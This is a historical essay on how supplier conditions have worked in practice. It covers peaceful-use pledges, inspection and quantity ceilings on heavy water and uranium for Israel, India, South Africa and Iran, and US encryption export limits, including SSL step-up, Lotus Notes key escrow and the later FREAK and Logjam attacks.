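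Israel's figures are hard to believe. The second figure was larger than the first, and it implies that Dimona had lost about 2 per cent of the original water a year, several times the rate Milhollin gives for CIRUS. Norway recovered half its water after the reactor had run for 27 years, and never received an account of the plutonium. The right to inspect gave Norway a legal basis for demanding the water back, but it did nothing to keep Israel's use peaceful while nobody exercised that right.

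Refusing to sell might have achieved more than requiring a promise of peaceful use. The Wisconsin Project's *Heavy Water Cheaters* argues that heavy water was the only ingredient Israel could not obtain without such a promise, because only Norway and the United States had any to export. Britain also had a stock, which somewhat weakens this claim, although that water had come from Norway too.

### From promises to safeguards

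Suppliers had begun to demand inspection before India's 1974 nuclear test. The 1963 agreements for the American reactors at Tarapur and the Canadian reactors in Rajasthan led to inspection as well as pledges of peaceful use, and the IAEA took over the American inspection rights at Tarapur in 1971. After the test, suppliers tried to close the remaining gaps.

The United States set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1975, and Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act in 1978. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* explains that the Act requires the United States to end nuclear exports to a non-nuclear-weapon state that detonates any nuclear explosive device, whatever its stated purpose. American agreements must also give the United States the right to demand the return of what it supplied and of any plutonium made with it. Canada's later agreement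 with India similarly covers peaceful and non-explosive purposes (Government of India, 2023).

The 1978 Act also required full-scope safeguards, meaning inspection of all of a buyer's nuclear facilities, not just the imported ones. This addressed the problem of substitution that arose with the British computers at Serpukhov. France had shown how easy substitution was with heavy water. It bought about 150 tons from the United States and a similar amount from Norway, then put the American water, which came with inspection rights, into civilian reactors and used the Norwegian water to make material for bombs. The Nuclear Suppliers Group did not make full-scope safeguards a condition of supply until 1992.

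Suppliers wanted a separate veto over reprocessing because inspection gives little warning once a country has pure plutonium. Milhollin estimated that plutonium from an Indian reprocessing plant could be turned into a bomb in one to three weeks. The IAEA would probably have needed about six months to evaluate a discrepancy and agree on a response. Measurement errors could also hide a theft. A plant that processed Tarapur's 1,300 kilograms of plutonium could lose 13 kilograms within a 1 per cent margin of error, or 130 kilograms within a 10 per cent margin.

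The 1956 heavy water contract already required consent to resale. The newer agreements also aim to track transfers inside the buyer's country. By 2012 India had given the United States assurances about such transfers for several state-owned bodies but not for private companies.

Old contracts were hard to reconcile with the new rules. India maintained that all its obligations at Tarapur would end when the agreement expired in 1993, which would have freed about 1,800 kilograms of plutonium for weapons. Washington insisted that the inspection and peaceful-use requirements lasted as long as India had the exports. Milhollin feared that the plutonium would be freed for weapons, but this does not seem to have happened, since a joint American and Indian statement in 2005 still described the Tarapur reactors as safeguarded.

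The United States also struggled to use fuel supplies to pressure India. It stopped exporting fuel for the Tarapur reactors after 1980 because India refused full-scope safeguards, but it arranged for France to take over. China and then Russia supplied the fuel after France adopted the full-scope rule in 1995. The French arrangement kept inspections in place at Tarapur but removed much of the pressure on India to open its other plants.

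### Whether the stronger conditions slowed India

India accepted delays to keep some reactors free of conditions. In 1976 it put up with an expensive delay to its second Rajasthan reactor rather than give Canada peaceful-use pledges for other Indian facilities. In the early 1980s it left a completed reactor at Madras idle for two years because using imported heavy water would have required inspections. These choices are good evidence that India took conditions backed by inspection seriously. If it had expected to break them without consequence, it would have signed, taken the water and started the reactor.

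The conditions mattered because India could not make enough heavy water itself. It had bought one production plant from Germany and built seven more with French and Swiss help, but fires and breakdowns kept output low at most of them, according to the Wisconsin Project's *India Moves from Smuggling to Exporting Heavy Water*. India could not run the Rajasthan reactors without imports, so it accepted permanent safeguards to get Soviet heavy water. At Madras, it refused such terms and waited until 1983, when it apparently made up the shortfall with covert supplies.

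Canada's conditions also did not cover copies. India built the Madras reactors from the Rajasthan design. Its agreement with Canada did not forbid this, so India could call the plutonium they produced unrestricted. Milhollin estimated in 1987 that the Madras reactors and a new research reactor could soon make enough plutonium for about 15 bombs a year. CIRUS made enough for perhaps two a year at its maximum output.

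The conditions therefore delayed a large expansion of India's plutonium supply by a few years, but they came too late to deny India a small arsenal. In June 1974 Canadian specialists told the US State Department (1974) that India probably had 50 to 100 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium, though they admitted this was closer to a guess than an estimate. At 5 to 8 kilograms per weapon, that was enough for 6 to 20 bombs. Rajiv Gandhi, then prime minister, said in 1985 that India could have made a bomb at any time in the previous ten or eleven years. Political choice probably delayed deployment more than a shortage of plutonium did.

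India tested nuclear weapons openly in 1998. In 2008, at Washington's urging, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted it from the full-scope requirement, under a deal that the Carnegie Endowment (2006) had criticised for leaving a third of India's reactors uninspected. The exemption let India buy foreign reactors and fuel again without giving up its weapons.

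## Quantity limits on uranium and heavy water

A limit on weight can prevent a government from making a bomb even if the government later abandons its promise of peaceful use, because a bomb requires a minimum amount of material.

Uranium and plutonium explode only above a certain mass. In a smaller piece, too many neutrons escape through the surface before they can split another nucleus, and the chain reaction dies out. A bare sphere of weapons-grade uranium must weigh roughly 50 kilograms to sustain a chain reaction, though bomb designers can use less by reflecting neutrons back into the metal or compressing it. The IAEA's planning figure for a first bomb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235) or 8 kilograms of plutonium. Both figures allow for losses in manufacture, and critics consider them too high.

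Inspectors can also check how much material a plant holds. They take the amount at the start of a period, add deliveries, subtract shipments and compare the result with what is there. This works well for intact fuel elements, which they can count, but less well at a reprocessing plant, where the fuel is dissolved and its plutonium can be measured only roughly. *Stopping the Indian Bomb* cites a 1983 news report that 6 kilograms of plutonium, about enough for one bomb, were missing at an Indian reprocessing plant. India did not tell the inspectors until they demanded details.

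### Six kilograms for research reactors

In the mid-1950s the United States began helping friendly countries build small research reactors. The National Security Council wanted the fuel to be unsuitable for weapons, and American planners set a limit of 20 per cent uranium-235. The 1955 agreement with Israel, published in the United Nations Treaty Series, also specified that the American uranium in Israel's custody could not contain more than 6 kilograms of uranium-235 at any time. The standard agreements of that period combined this quantity ceiling with the 20 per cent enrichment limit, which was in effect a performance ceiling. They also allowed some extra fuel to cover spent elements that were cooling or in transit.

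Six kilograms of uranium-235 at 20 per cent enrichment comes to 30 kilograms of uranium. Even if a country had extracted all the uranium-235, it would have had only about a quarter of the IAEA's figure for a bomb. It would also have needed an enrichment plant, which very few countries had in 1955. The weight limit was a stronger barrier than the enrichment limit, because about nine-tenths of the work of making weapons-grade uranium is already done by the time it reaches 20 per cent. A country that later built a small enrichment plant could have done the remaining enrichment fairly quickly, but it would still have had too little uranium for a bomb.

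The ceiling applied to the stock held in the country at any one time, so a reactor could run for decades on fresh deliveries as long as the spent fuel left the country. American agreements required buyers to have spent fuel reprocessed in the United States or at a plant that Washington approved, which also gave Washington control over the plutonium in the fuel.

Later agreements raised the amounts quickly. In 1956, agreements with Australia, the Netherlands and Switzerland allowed each country up to 500 kilograms of uranium-235 over ten years, of which up to 6 kilograms could be enriched to 90 per cent for testing reactor materials. Belgium's limit for this highly enriched material was 8 kilograms, apparently because Washington wanted to show that Belgium had a preferred position. By 1958 the United States had agreed to supply Japan with 2,700 kilograms over ten years and Italy with 7,000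 over twenty.

These larger ceilings mostly reflected how much fuel the buyer's reactors would burn. Power reactors need far more uranium than research reactors, although they use it at only a few per cent enrichment. The IAEA's planning figure for such fuel is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, since a country would have to enrich it much further to make a weapon. Italy's allowance was more than 90 times that. Low enrichment, inspection and control over spent fuel had to provide the protection that the 6-kilogram limit had once provided by itself.

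In 1990 Iraq began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from French and Soviet research reactor fuel. It had roughly enough for one bomb and hoped to finish before inspectors could stop it, but the 1991 Gulf War interrupted the work. A country held to the 1955 limits would not have had enough uranium to make the attempt worthwhile.

The limits did not block other routes to a bomb. Israel's 1955 agreement was still in force in the mid-1970s, when officials asked the US Congress to extend it by two years. By then Israel had probably been making weapons for years with plutonium from the Dimona reactor, which needed no enriched uranium.

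### The first ton of heavy water each year

In 1974 ten governments, including Norway, the Soviet Union, the United States and West Germany, listed the nuclear goods that they would sell to countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty only under inspection. The list, which appears in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Members Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material* (1974), covers heavy water for reactors only in amounts above 200 kilograms of deuterium atoms per recipient country in any 12 months. Deuterium makes up about a fifth of heavy water by weight, so the threshold is about one ton of heavy water. The governments considered smaller amounts "insignificant for practical purposes".

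Unlike a licence ceiling, a threshold like this lets a supplier sell more than a ton if the buyer accepts inspection. It limits only what a buyer can get without inspection, much as an exemption for small orders did in the 2025 rule on AI chips.

Milhollin (1988), in *Testimony*, a statement to a West German parliamentary committee, estimated that a reactor with about 20 tons of heavy water could make enough plutonium for one bomb a year. A buyer who stayed just under the limit of one ton a year from one supplier would need more than 20 years to collect 20 tons. But heavy water lasts for decades, so the buyer could stockpile it. The list also has no provision for governments to pool their figures, so a buyer could presumably take nearly a ton a year from each of several suppliers.

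According to the IAEA's *Communication dated 13 November 2025 received from the Permanent Mission of Denmark* (2025), the threshold for heavy water is still 200 kilograms of deuterium, but it now applies to each calendar year. A buyer could therefore take almost a ton of heavy water in December and almost another ton in January, which would have exceeded the limit under the original wording. Suppliers have tightened the limits on some other reactor materials. The threshold for nuclear-grade graphite, which can also let a reactor run on natural uranium, has fallen from 30 tons a year to 1 kilogram, and the threshold for zirconium fuel tubes from 500 kilograms to 10.

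American rules also limit the size of each shipment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lets anyone export heavy water for nuclear use to most countries without applying for a licence, up to 50 kilograms per shipment and 1,000 kilograms per country each year. Reaching the annual limit therefore takes at least 20 shipments, which should make stockpiling easier to notice. For a list of more sensitive countries, the NRC's *General license for the export of deuterium for nuclear end use* cuts the limits to 5 kilograms per shipment and 25 kilograms per year.

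Suppliers did not always apply the conditions above the threshold either. In December 1976, two years after the Soviet Union had accepted the list, American diplomats investigated a Soviet delivery of heavy water to India without a safeguards agreement. The Soviets blamed the IAEA's staff, but the US Mission to the IAEA concluded in *Soviet Delivery of Heavy Water to India* (1976) that Soviet officials had been lax.

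### How the Hempel shipments reached India

Much of the heavy water that India secretly obtained in the 1980s came through Alfred Hempel, a nuclear materials broker in Düsseldorf. Milhollin (1988), in *Germany's Heavy Water Laundry*, reconstructed two of the deliveries. Hempel's company had usually bought one or two tons of Norwegian heavy water a year, but in 1983 it ordered 15.18 tons. It promised to use the water for peaceful research and not to re-export it to any country outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. West Germany certified that the company had undertaken to import the water, and Norway then licensed the export to Frankfurt. The aircraft flew to Basel instead, picked up about 5.6 tons of Soviet heavy water and went on to Bombay.

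This order was 15 times the threshold, so the exemption for small amounts did not cause the failure. Norway relied on a certificate from a friendly government that had signed the treaty, and nobody confirmed that the water had arrived. The size of the order should have prompted questions. According to Der Spiegel, Hempel's company had named a state research institute at Jülich as the destination, but the institute had no use for 15 tons.

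The threshold did matter in the second delivery, 6.8 tons of Soviet heavy water in 1985. Roland Timerbaev, a Soviet official at the United Nations, said that a group of companies had ordered amounts such as 900, 950 and 700 kilograms, each below the one-ton limit. They then passed the water to a single company. The supposed customers were in different European Community countries, so a supplier that counted exports by country would have seen only small totals.

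Citing shipping declarations, company audits and diplomatic cables, the Wisconsin Project reports that India secretly imported at least 80 tons of Soviet heavy water and 26.5 tons of Norwegian heavy water from 1983 to 1989. Another of its studies puts the Norwegian total at 27.7 tons, including 12.5 tons that went through Romania in 1986. American officials also said that Hempel had shipped hundreds of tons from China. The Chinese shipments may have mattered most, but the public evidence for them is much thinner.

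The documented flights were too small to explain how India ran its new reactors. In Foreign Policy's *Dateline New Delhi* (1986), Milhollin compared India's domestic production and acknowledged imports with what its reactors needed. He found a shortage of 68 tons of uninspected heavy water in 1983 and 293 tons in 1985. India could have covered the 1983 shortage legally by draining a reactor that was out of service. The 1985 shortage was too large for that, and it far exceeded his estimated margin of error of about 60 tons. The two deliveries he later reconstructed supplied about 28 tons, less than a tenth of the 1985 shortage. China probably supplied much of the rest, unless India took it from stocks under inspection.

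India denied the imports. Down To Earth's *Absurd charge* reports that P. K. Iyengar, chairman of India's Atomic Energy Commission, told Norway that India produced and even exported heavy water and did not need Norway's. That answer was plausible by the early 1990s but poor for 1983, because India's own auditor reported output of about 190 tons from 1978 to 1986, when the country's four uninspected reactors needed about 600. A Norwegian prosecutor also confirmed that the 15 tons had ended up in Bombay, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988).

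Several governments noticed Hempel's trade long before anyone stopped it. The United States complained to West Germany in 1981 and again in 1986, Switzerland asked for information in 1985, and Norway requested an investigation in 1988. West Germany refused every time, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Bombs for the World*. It told Switzerland that it could not compel Hempel's company to reveal where the heavy water had gone. The fine for misusing an import certificate was 50,000 marks, while the 1983 Norwegian shipment was worth nearly $4 million on the legal market.

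Some of the countries involved then tightened their rules. After Switzerland changed its law, a 4-ton Soviet load bound for India in January 1986 went through Amsterdam instead. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1989) reported that Norway had written its decision to stop exports into law, with an exception for tiny research shipments. West Germany strengthened its export laws from 1990, largely because of a separate scandal over a chemical weapons plant in Libya. These changes came too late to recover the heavy water, and Norway announced in 1992 that it had no legal means to make India return it. By the mid-1990s Indian plants were producing an estimated 366 tons a year, and India had agreed to sell 100 tons to South Korea.

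### South Africa's own enrichment plant

The United States signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with South Africa in 1957 and later supplied a research reactor, SAFARI-1, along with highly enriched fuel. The reactor was under inspection, and there is no public evidence that South Africa used the reactor's American fuel for weapons. The uranium for its bombs came from a South African plant that no foreign inspector visited.

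South Africa mined large amounts of uranium and lacked only the means to enrich it. In 1970 Prime Minister John Vorster announced that South African scientists had developed an enrichment process. A pilot plant at Valindaba began partial operation at the end of 1974 and produced its first highly enriched uranium in 1978. South Africa built six bombs, each with about 55 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and then dismantled them. President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the programme in 1993.

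The United States stopped supplying fuel for South Africa's SAFARI-1 reactor in the mid-1970s. The 1978 requirement for full-scope safeguards then blocked further supplies, including fuel for the Koeberg power station, because South Africa refused to accept the safeguards.

The cut-off cannot be why South Africa began enriching uranium, because the pilot plant was already under construction. It did give South Africa a civilian reason to continue. The country used its own uranium to fuel SAFARI-1 and built a larger plant to supply Koeberg. The decision to make weapons owed more to the government's isolation and its fear of Soviet and Cuban forces in Angola. Continued American fuel supplies might have preserved some influence in Pretoria, but they would not have removed those fears. South Africa could also have accepted the fuel while running Valindaba in secret.

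Milhollin cites a report attributed to British intelligence that Hempel's companies also sent South Africa 60 tons of low-enriched uranium in 1981, and says that American intelligence confirmed the transfer. He calculated that South Africa could make three times as many bombs from this uranium as from the same amount of natural uranium. But South Africa was looking for fuel for Koeberg, so the purchase alone does not prove a military purpose.

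### The cap on Iran's stocks

By 2015 Iran, like South Africa before it, could enrich uranium itself, so limits on imported fuel could not have contained its programme. The nuclear agreement it reached that year with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China therefore limited how much material Iran could hold, wherever it came from. For 15 years Iran could keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, or the equivalent in other forms, and this material could be enriched to no more than 3.67 per cent.

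That amount of gas contains about 203 kilograms of uranium, including 7.4 kilograms of uranium-235, which is close to the 6 kilograms in the 1955 agreements. But the 1955 buyers depended on American deliveries, whereas Iran could rebuild its stock with its own centrifuges. The agreement therefore also restricted the number and type of centrifuges, and inspectors used seals, cameras, instruments that measured enrichment continuously, and frequent visits. Iran shipped about 11 tons of low-enriched uranium to Russia before the limits took effect in January 2016. American officials estimated that the agreement lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

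Iran's heavy water limit was 130 tons, falling to 90 once a redesigned reactor at Arak started up. Iran could keep making heavy water as long as it sold or stored the surplus abroad. The limit was far more than a plutonium programme needs, so the restriction on the reactor itself was more important. Iran removed the original core and filled it with concrete.

Inspectors twice found Iran above the heavy water limit in 2016, at 130.9 tons in February and 130.1 in November. Iran argued that the agreement gave 130 tons only as an estimate of its needs, but it shipped water out both times. The uranium stock stayed below 300 kilograms in the agency's reports through 2018. Critics objected that the parties had agreed not to count some uranium they considered hard to recover, in waste and other forms. The official total was therefore somewhat lower than the actual stock, though the uncounted material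 was of little immediate use for a bomb.

The cap resembled a treaty more than an export licence because Iran had accepted it in return for sanctions relief. It covered uranium that Iran had mined and enriched at home, which no supplier could have licensed. A serious violation would bring back sanctions, whereas a supplier whose licence terms are broken can usually do little more than refuse the next shipment. Formally, the agreement was a set of political commitments that the UN Security Council endorsed, and the US Senate never voted to ratify it. One part did work like export licensing, in that governments needed the Security Council's approval for each sale of certain nuclear goods to Iran.

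President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although inspectors still reported that Iran was within the limits. Iran stayed within them for about another year. In May 2019 Washington also ended the sanctions waivers that had helped Iran send surplus uranium and heavy water abroad. Iran could then comply only by cutting production. It exceeded the uranium stock limit and the enrichment limit that July, and the heavy water limit in November.

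The IAEA's inspectors promptly reported each step Iran took beyond the limits, but they had no power to reverse them. In 2021 Iran began enriching uranium to 20 per cent in January, restricting inspections in February and enriching to 60 per cent in April. By June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment sites, it had about 440 kilograms of uranium at 60 per cent. By the IAEA's planning figure, that was enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. After the attacks the inspectors lost access to the stock and could no longer confirm where it was.

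## Encryption limited by key length and by approved user

Because buyers can copy software freely, the United States limited the strength of exported encryption rather than the number of copies, and made exceptions for certain users.

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a string of binary digits (bits), can read it. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and wanted to keep reading them. American law did not restrict encryption at home, so export controls were the agency's only effective way to limit the encryption people used abroad, as Altman and McGlone explain in *Demystifying U.S. Encryption Export Controls*, a 1996 law review essay. According to the National Research Council, senior intelligence officials accepted that they would gradually lose access to foreign messages, so the controls aimed only to delay that loss.

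### Why each added bit doubles the search

Someone who intercepts an encrypted message can try every possible key until the result makes sense, which is called a brute-force search. Each bit added to the key doubles the work, because every existing key can now end in 0 or 1. On average, the searcher finds the right key after trying about half the possible keys.

In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology broke a 40-bit key in eight days on a single $83,000 graphics computer. The National Research Council reports that it tested about 830,000 keys a second. At that rate, trying all 2^40 keys takes 1.1 trillion ÷ 830,000 = 1.3 million seconds, or about 15 days. The same computer would need far longer for longer keys:

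| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 15 days |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 2,750 years |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10^19 | 700,000 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.3 × 10^25 years |

A searcher can shorten these times by using more or better computers. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, used about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers to break the 40-bit encryption on an order form sent to Netscape, the leading browser company. The search also took eight days, on machines that many other people could have used.

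The 56-bit key lasted only slightly longer. In June 1997 volunteers using thousands of ordinary computers linked over the internet found one in a public contest. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found another in 56 hours with a machine built for less than $250,000. Its custom chips tested about 90 billion keys a second, roughly 100,000 times as many as the student's computer, and it cost about three times as much. Even this machine would have needed about 10^20 years to try every 128-bit key. A 40-bit key therefore protected against casual snoops, a 56-bit key against anyone without a large budget until about 1997, and a 128-bit key against anyone who had to rely on brute force.

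### From munitions to retail software

Until 1983 every encryption export needed its own licence from the State Department, which treated encryption as a munition. The department then relaxed the rules in stages. In 1992 it agreed with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, to let mass-market programs with 40-bit keys move to the Commerce Department's more lenient list. After one government review, the vendor could generally sell such a program abroad without seeking further approval.

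The National Research Council found no technical analysis behind the choice of 40 bits and thought it was probably a political compromise. A key of fixed length also gets weaker as computers improve. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, a search costs half as much after that time, as if the key had lost one bit. The general ceiling nevertheless stayed at 40 bits for more than four years.

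Some users could get stronger encryption. Products designed only for banking could be of any strength, because officials thought the world's financial system was worth protecting. The State Department also usually granted licences for stronger products to American-controlled firms abroad, and to banks for their internal communications. These last two exemptions were unwritten practice, so companies could not be sure of getting them. Officials assured one American company that a licence to use its own software with its foreign offices would be a formality, but the company was still waiting more than a year later. Another multinational had trouble installing encryption at a customer support site in China because a Chinese company owned the site. Intruders then apparently copied files there.

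In October 1996 the Clinton administration tried to use the ceiling to persuade vendors to build in key recovery, which lets a third party keep a spare key that the police or intelligence agencies can obtain. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, companies could export key-recovery products with keys of any length. They could also export 56-bit products without key recovery, but only if they agreed to develop a recovery system within two years. The administration moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department and gave the Justice Department a vote on export policy.

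The administration soon relaxed the controls. In May 1997 it agreed to approve products of any key length designed for financial transactions. In 1998 it dropped the key-recovery commitment and allowed 56-bit exports to nearly every country after one review. It also let American companies send encryption of any strength to their foreign subsidiaries, and extended the banks' favourable treatment to insurers, health organisations and, with some restrictions, online merchants. By then a private group had shown that it could break a 56-bit key in under three days, so a well-equipped agency could still read messages encrypted under the new general ceiling.

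In September 1999 the administration announced it would largely abandon the ceiling. Under the rules of January 2000, companies could sell retail encryption of any key length to anyone outside the seven countries the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism. They still had to submit products for technical review and report many of their exports. The administration had faced years of industry complaints, bills in Congress to loosen the controls, and a May 1999 ruling by a federal appeals court that the restrictions on publishing encryption code violated free speech.

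### Browsers that unlocked for approved servers

The exemption for banks became awkward once banks went online, because a bank could get a licence for its own software but its customers abroad used ordinary export browsers limited to 40-bit keys. Microsoft (1996) offered a 128-bit version of Internet Explorer only to users in the United States. They had to complete an online affidavit while the company checked where the request came from.

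Netscape and Microsoft solved the problem by making the bank's server unlock strong encryption in the customer's browser. *SSL step-up*, a patent by Weinstein, Weinstein and Elgamal, describes Netscape's method. SSL was the protocol that browsers used for secure connections. Each connection began with a handshake, in which the browser listed the kinds of encryption it could use, and the server chose one and sent a certificate proving its identity. An export browser first offered only weak encryption. If the server's certificate carried a special mark from an issuer on a list built into the browser, the browser started a second handshake and offered strong encryption as well.

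The browser needed two handshakes because it had to state its options before it saw the certificate. The first connection exposed no private data because the browser sent none until the second handshake had finished. Browser users could not add issuers to the list, and the issuers signed contracts to supply the special certificates only to authorised users such as banks, according to Unmitigated Risk's *Understanding Server Gated Cryptography*.

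Microsoft (1997) announced that more than 20 banks would use its version, including Wells Fargo in the United States, Nedcor in South Africa and Produbanco in Ecuador. The condition worked well for these banks, whose customers could get 128-bit encryption without applying for anything.

The control was weak because every export browser already contained the strong encryption code. In February 1998, about eight months after Netscape received its export permission, a free program called Fortify altered the browser to use strong encryption with any site that supported it, as McCullagh (1998) reported in *Fortification*. One Netscape programmer feared that the government would revoke the company's export licence. The program's author, Farrell McKay, was in Australia, and a month later he announced an OS/2 version in *Fortify for Netscape on OS/2* (McKay, 1998).

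The lock therefore did not stop anyone willing to install a small free program. It still affected people who used the browser as it came, and many users never change such settings. As late as 2003, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of New Jersey was giving the public instructions, titled *Determining if Your Browser Supports 128-Bit Encryption*, for checking whether they had a 40-bit or 56-bit browser and needed to upgrade.

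### Lotus Notes and the government's 24 bits

The breaking of 40-bit keys had hurt Notes, an email and document-sharing program from the IBM subsidiary Lotus. Ray Ozzie, who led its development, said customers had "basically lost confidence in 40-bit cryptography", according to *Crippled Notes export encryption* (1996), a news report. Lotus then negotiated an export version with 64-bit keys, on condition that the US government could easily obtain 24 of those bits.

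Charlie Kaufman, who worked on the security of Lotus Notes, described its encryption in a mailing-list post, *Re: Lotus Notes* (1996). By his account, the software chose a random 64-bit key, encrypted 24 of its bits with a public key the government had supplied, and attached the result to the message. The government could recover those 24 bits with the matching private key and then search for the other 40. Anyone else had to search all 64, which takes 2^24, or about 17 million, times as long.

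This design needed two safeguards. First, Notes mixed secret random data into the encrypted portion. Otherwise, an outsider could have encrypted all 17 million possible values of the 24 bits with the public key, looked for a match and then searched only the remaining 40 bits, as the government could. Second, to keep the sender from deleting the government's portion, the recipient's copy of Notes recalculated it and would not decrypt the message if it was missing or wrong.

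Kaufman admitted that software alone could not fully prevent tampering. But users who wanted to escape the condition had to alter both the sender's and the recipient's copies, whereas Fortify had to change only one browser, so the Lotus lock was probably harder to defeat in practice. The government also still had to search for 40 bits of the key to read each message, which made the scheme better suited to reading the mail of chosen targets than everyone's.

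The condition did more damage to customers' trust. In November 1997 the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet reported that members of parliament, 15,000 tax agency employees and defence staff were using Notes. A data security chief at the defence department and the director of parliament both said they had not known about the arrangement. The report, translated in Metzger (1997), *The Key Escrow Shoe Drops in Sweden*, also cited a survey in which about 60 Swedish companies opposed depositing keys in the United States. Kaufman later pointed out that Lotus had announced the arrangement publicly in January 1996, in a message quoted by Trei (1999), *RE: more re Encryption Technology Limits Eased*. He was right, but the announcement did little to reassure a foreign parliament. The condition left customers protected from criminals and competitors but exposed to a foreign government, which worried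 some of them more.

### Strong encryption from other countries

Buyers who disliked American terms could buy encryption from other countries. In June 1999 a team led from George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997 (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*). Britain made the most (139), followed by Germany (104). At least 167 of the 805 products used algorithms stronger than the 56-bit standard.

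The team updated a database that the security company Trusted Information Systems had started in 1993. It posted requests for information to mailing lists and newsgroups, checked trade directories and searched company websites, where it found most of the new products. This is a reasonable way to establish that strong encryption was on sale in many countries. It does not show how many people bought it, and a program with a dozen users counts the same as one with a million. Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the research.

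Quality is also hard to judge from product descriptions. Hoffman and colleagues considered foreign and American products comparable on average. But the National Research Council reported that, in an earlier round of the survey, the researchers had obtained fewer than 10 per cent of the products they had brochures for. The council read some of the brochures and found serious mistakes. One British product accepted passwords made only of letters and digits, ignored the difference between capital and small letters, and only advised against using fewer than six characters. Six such characters allow 36^6, or about 2.2 billion, combinations, equivalent to a 31-bit key. At 830,000 guesses a second, a computer could try them all in about 44 minutes. The council suspected that American security products were no better on average.

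The best evidence that the controls helped a foreign competitor concerns Brokat, a German company that barely existed in 1994. It offered German banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape or Microsoft browsers, and by 1998 had half of the European internet banking market, according to a presidential advisory committee whose findings Hoffman and colleagues reprinted. Encryption made up no more than a tenth of Brokat's revenue, but the company used it to win customers and then sold them other software. Brokat already had a foothold when Washington exempted banks' online services in 1997.

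American companies also had legal ways around the controls. A company could sell a program without encryption to a foreign partner, which could add the encryption and resell the product from a country with looser rules. Until December 1998, the Wassenaar Arrangement, the successor to CoCom, did not restrict mass-market encryption software. Its members then agreed to review exports with keys longer than 64 bits, only a year before the United States stopped requiring licences for most of its own encryption exports.

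### Whether the controls failed or bought time

The controls seem to have failed against governments and other determined users. Major powers designed their own encryption, which the National Research Council described as practically unbreakable. Many other people could download strong encryption programs. The council thought the hostile states of most interest to American intelligence would probably also be the least reluctant to pirate American software. For such targets, a key-length ceiling on exports could at most have removed one convenient source of encryption.

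The controls had a greater effect on mass-market software. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their browser or email program rather than seek out a separate product. Very few foreign vendors offered general-purpose programs with encryption built in, and American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales. The council concluded that the controls had slowed the use of encryption worldwide, though it could not determine by how much. Few people used encryption in the United States either, where there was no legal limit, so lack of interest probably accounted for some of the low use abroad.

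Browsers offer a better comparison, because vendors already had strong versions they could not export. Internet Explorer had a 128-bit version for Americans by August 1996, but ordinary users abroad had to wait until the rules changed in January 2000. Netscape then offered 128-bit browsers in 23 languages, according to InternetNews' *Netscape Goes International with Strong-Encryption Browser*. The speed of the change suggests that the obstacle had been the export rules rather than engineering or lack of demand. The delay for general browsing was about three and a half years, or less for anyone who installed Fortify. Kaufman opposed the controls but granted in 1996 that they had succeeded by one important measure, since no encryption system had come into mass use worldwide and most communications were still unencrypted.

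This delay also affected Americans. One worldwide version was cheaper to sell and support than two, so vendors often gave their domestic customers export-strength encryption. Netscape offered a stronger browser in American shops, but far more Americans used the weaker one because they could download it. The FBI told the National Research Council that export controls might have slowed the spread of encryption inside the United States. The FBI had reason to welcome that effect, though it would be bad for companies that needed to protect their data.

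The controls therefore delayed strong encryption as intended, at least in the products most people used. The amount of intelligence gained from the delay is secret, so we cannot judge whether it was worth the lost sales and weaker security. The attempt to trade higher ceilings for key recovery failed. The administration dropped the condition within two years and then allowed exports without it.

### Weak keys that outlasted the rules

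The export rules also left flaws in internet software that researchers were still finding 15 years later. Besides the 40-bit ceiling, the 1992 terms set a 512-bit limit on the public keys that programs used to exchange secret keys. Public keys have to be much longer than secret ones because an attacker can break them by solving a mathematical problem, such as factoring a large number, which is far quicker than trying every key. By 2015 anyone with as little as $100 could, within hours, break a 512-bit key of the kind that export browsers had used, according to Feisty Duck, a publisher of security guides.

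Modern browsers no longer requested export-grade encryption, but many servers still supported it. In March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, an attack that exploited this. An attacker between a user and a website altered the browser's opening message to request an export-grade key. The server sent one, and a bug in many browsers made them accept it even though they had not requested it. The attacker could then break the key and read or change the traffic.

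Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet for servers that still accepted export-grade keys. On 3 March, 36.7 per cent of secure web servers with browser-trusted certificates accepted them, as did 26.3 per cent of all secure servers and 9.6 per cent of those at the million most popular domains. The share among trusted servers soon fell to 6.5 per cent as operators changed their settings. But a week after the announcement, the websites of the US Senate and the Securities and Exchange Commission were still on the list of sites that accepted these keys.

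A second attack, Logjam, exploited a flaw in the protocol rather than a browser bug. It targeted Diffie-Hellman, another method of agreeing on a secret key, which relies on a large prime number. The server signed the prime it sent, but the signature did not cover whether the connection was export-grade or ordinary, so an attacker could pass off a weak 512-bit prime as part of a normal connection. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, the paper that introduced the attack, found that 8.4 per cent of secure sites among the top million domains were vulnerable. For all servers with trusted certificates, the paper gives 3.4 per cent in one place and 4.9 per cent in another.

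Logjam was especially easy to repeat because 92 per cent of the vulnerable popular sites used one of two primes. After about a week of preparation for each prime, the researchers could break individual connections in a median of 70 seconds.

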